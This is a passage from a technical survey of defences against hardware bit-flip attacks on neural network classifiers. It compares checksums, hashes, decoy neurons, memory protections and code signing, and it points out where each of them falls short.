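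Other defences leave the weights in their usual format and look for changes while the program runs. RADAR (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each, designed to catch changes in the top bits. A checksum could, for example, add up the codes in a group and keep the two bits of the total worth 128 and 256. Flipping one sign bit changes the total by 128, and flipping two in the same direction changes it by 256, so the checksum changes in both cases. Two flips in opposite directions cancel and go undetected. An attacker who knows the groups could look for such pairs, so a short checksum protects better if its grouping is secret.

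HASHTAG (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) instead compares hashes of the network's layers with values recorded before deployment. NeuroPots (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) plants decoys, called honey neurons and honey weights, that look like attractive targets, so the program has to check only the decoys. The table gives the figures that *DeepNcode* cites from the three papers.

| Defence | Detection rate | Extra computation | Extra memory | Condition for it to work |
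|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, ResNet-18 | 96.1% | under 1% | 5.6 KB | The attacker cannot alter the checksums |
| HASHTAG, ResNet-18 | 100% | 0.01% | 1.8 KB | The attacker cannot alter the stored hashes |
| NeuroPots | not given | under 10% | up to 1.3% | The attacker's search chooses decoys |

*DeepNcode* objects that an attacker could defeat RADAR by also flipping one bit in a checksum. It also notes that RADAR needs secure memory on the processor chip for some of its data. If that data includes the checksums, Rowhammer in main memory cannot reach them, so the objection applies only to a version that stores them next to the weights.

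The defences' own developers measured these rates, and a rate of 100% applies only to the attacks they tried. All three defences monitor weights in memory after loading, so they may miss a flip elsewhere. NeuroPots, for example, uses decoys to catch an attacker who searches for valuable weights, but CoarseHammer flips random bits in biases, so decoys would not affect which bits it flips. A developer could include the biases and scales in a hash with very little extra computation, since they are so small.

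Detection also does not repair the model, as Abumandour and colleagues found with *DeepDyve*, so an alarm needs to trigger a reload from an intact copy.

Aegis (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce the damage instead of detecting it. It attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers and stops the computation at one chosen at random, so an attacker cannot predict which layers an image will pass through. *DeepNcode* reports that Aegis cut attack success rates by a factor of five to ten but more than tripled the size of small networks.

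### Protecting memory

Hardware can protect everything in memory, including biases, scales and program code. Error correction is the best-known example. It stopped the earlier attacks on graphics cards, but GPUThor later got past it. Other measures specifically target Rowhammer. The refresh-based protection in most DDR4 memory cannot track every row, which helps attackers evade it. Per-row activation counting, an option in newer DDR5 memory, gives each row its own counter, so there are no untracked rows to exploit. The memory still has to act before its weakest cells flip.

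BlockHammer (Yağlıkçı, Patel and colleagues, 2021) slows down programs that activate the same memory rows suspiciously often. DNN-Defender (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) swaps data between rows so the attacker's bit flips no longer land where planned. According to *DeepNcode*, this makes a targeted attack no more effective than a random one, but reduces speed and takes up some chip area. For int8 weights, that would be nearly as good as stopping the attack, but it would help far less with 32-bit biases.

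An operator can also keep an attacker's data away from the network's. Rowhammer affects only nearby rows, so an operating system could leave unused rows between different programs' data, and a company could avoid running its classifier on a machine it shares with strangers. Small arrays could stay on the processor chip. ResNet-18's 32-bit biases, for example, take up only 23 KB. Moving them out of DRAM would protect CoarseHammer's main targets from Rowhammer, but not from a laser or a voltage fault.

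### Why a signature is not enough

A digital signature lets a device check that a model file is exactly the one its developer signed. The device hashes the file and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches the hash. An attacker who changes any number of bits in the file, on a server or in transit, would need the developer's secret key to produce a matching signature, so a signature is a strong defence against this kind of tampering.

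The check verifies the file only when the software loads it. The processor then computes with the copy in memory, perhaps for weeks, so the software has to hash that copy to detect a bit that flips after loading.

Hashing the weights of a small network repeatedly can take little processor time. At an assumed speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing the 26 MB of weights in an int8 ResNet-50 takes 26 milliseconds, so a check every ten seconds would use about 0.3% of one core's time. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, hammering the chosen bits of VGG-16 took more than a minute, so a check every ten seconds would probably have caught the attack partway. An attack that needs only two or three flips could still cause several seconds of wrong answers before the next check.

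| Measure | What it covers | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checked at loading | The whole file, including biases and scales | Between signing and loading |
| Repeated hash of the copy in memory | Every array that the hash includes | After loading, with a delay of up to one interval |
| Error-correcting code | All data and code in that memory | While they are in memory, for a few flips per group |
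| Refreshing, counting or slowing row activations | All data and code in DRAM, against Rowhammer only | While they are in DRAM |
| Storage on the processor chip | The arrays kept there, against faults in DRAM | While they stay on the chip |

A signature and repeated hashing complement each other, but both depend on the checking software being uncompromised. An attacker who controls the operating system can skip the check or replace the expected value.

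### Attacks on the program's code

The same limit applies to every defence that protects only the weights. The instructions of the program that loads the weights, multiplies them by the inputs and compares the scores are also bits in memory. If a fault changes one of those instructions, the answers can be wrong even when the weights are intact. Binarized weights, longer codewords, checksums of the weights and int8's cap on how far a flip can move a weight give no protection against this.

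Researchers have shown this with several kinds of fault. *DeepNcode* describes a 2018 experiment in which Breier, Hou and colleagues used a laser to make a chip skip instructions, causing a small network to misclassify its inputs. Zhang and colleagues mention attacks that disturb a chip's clock and disrupt the calculation of activations. They also cite *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that flips a single bit in the code that runs a network. The attack is not tailored to one model's weights, so replacing or retraining the model would not remove the weakness.

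*DeepNcode* excludes such attacks on the grounds that program code is normally in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. This is reasonable for a microcontroller that runs its program directly from flash, but phones, desktops and servers copy programs into DRAM before running them, which exposes the code to the same faults as the weights. Checking a program's signature at loading does not reveal later bit flips, just as with a signed model file. On these machines, hashing has to cover both the code and the weights, and the code that computes the hashes needs its own protection.
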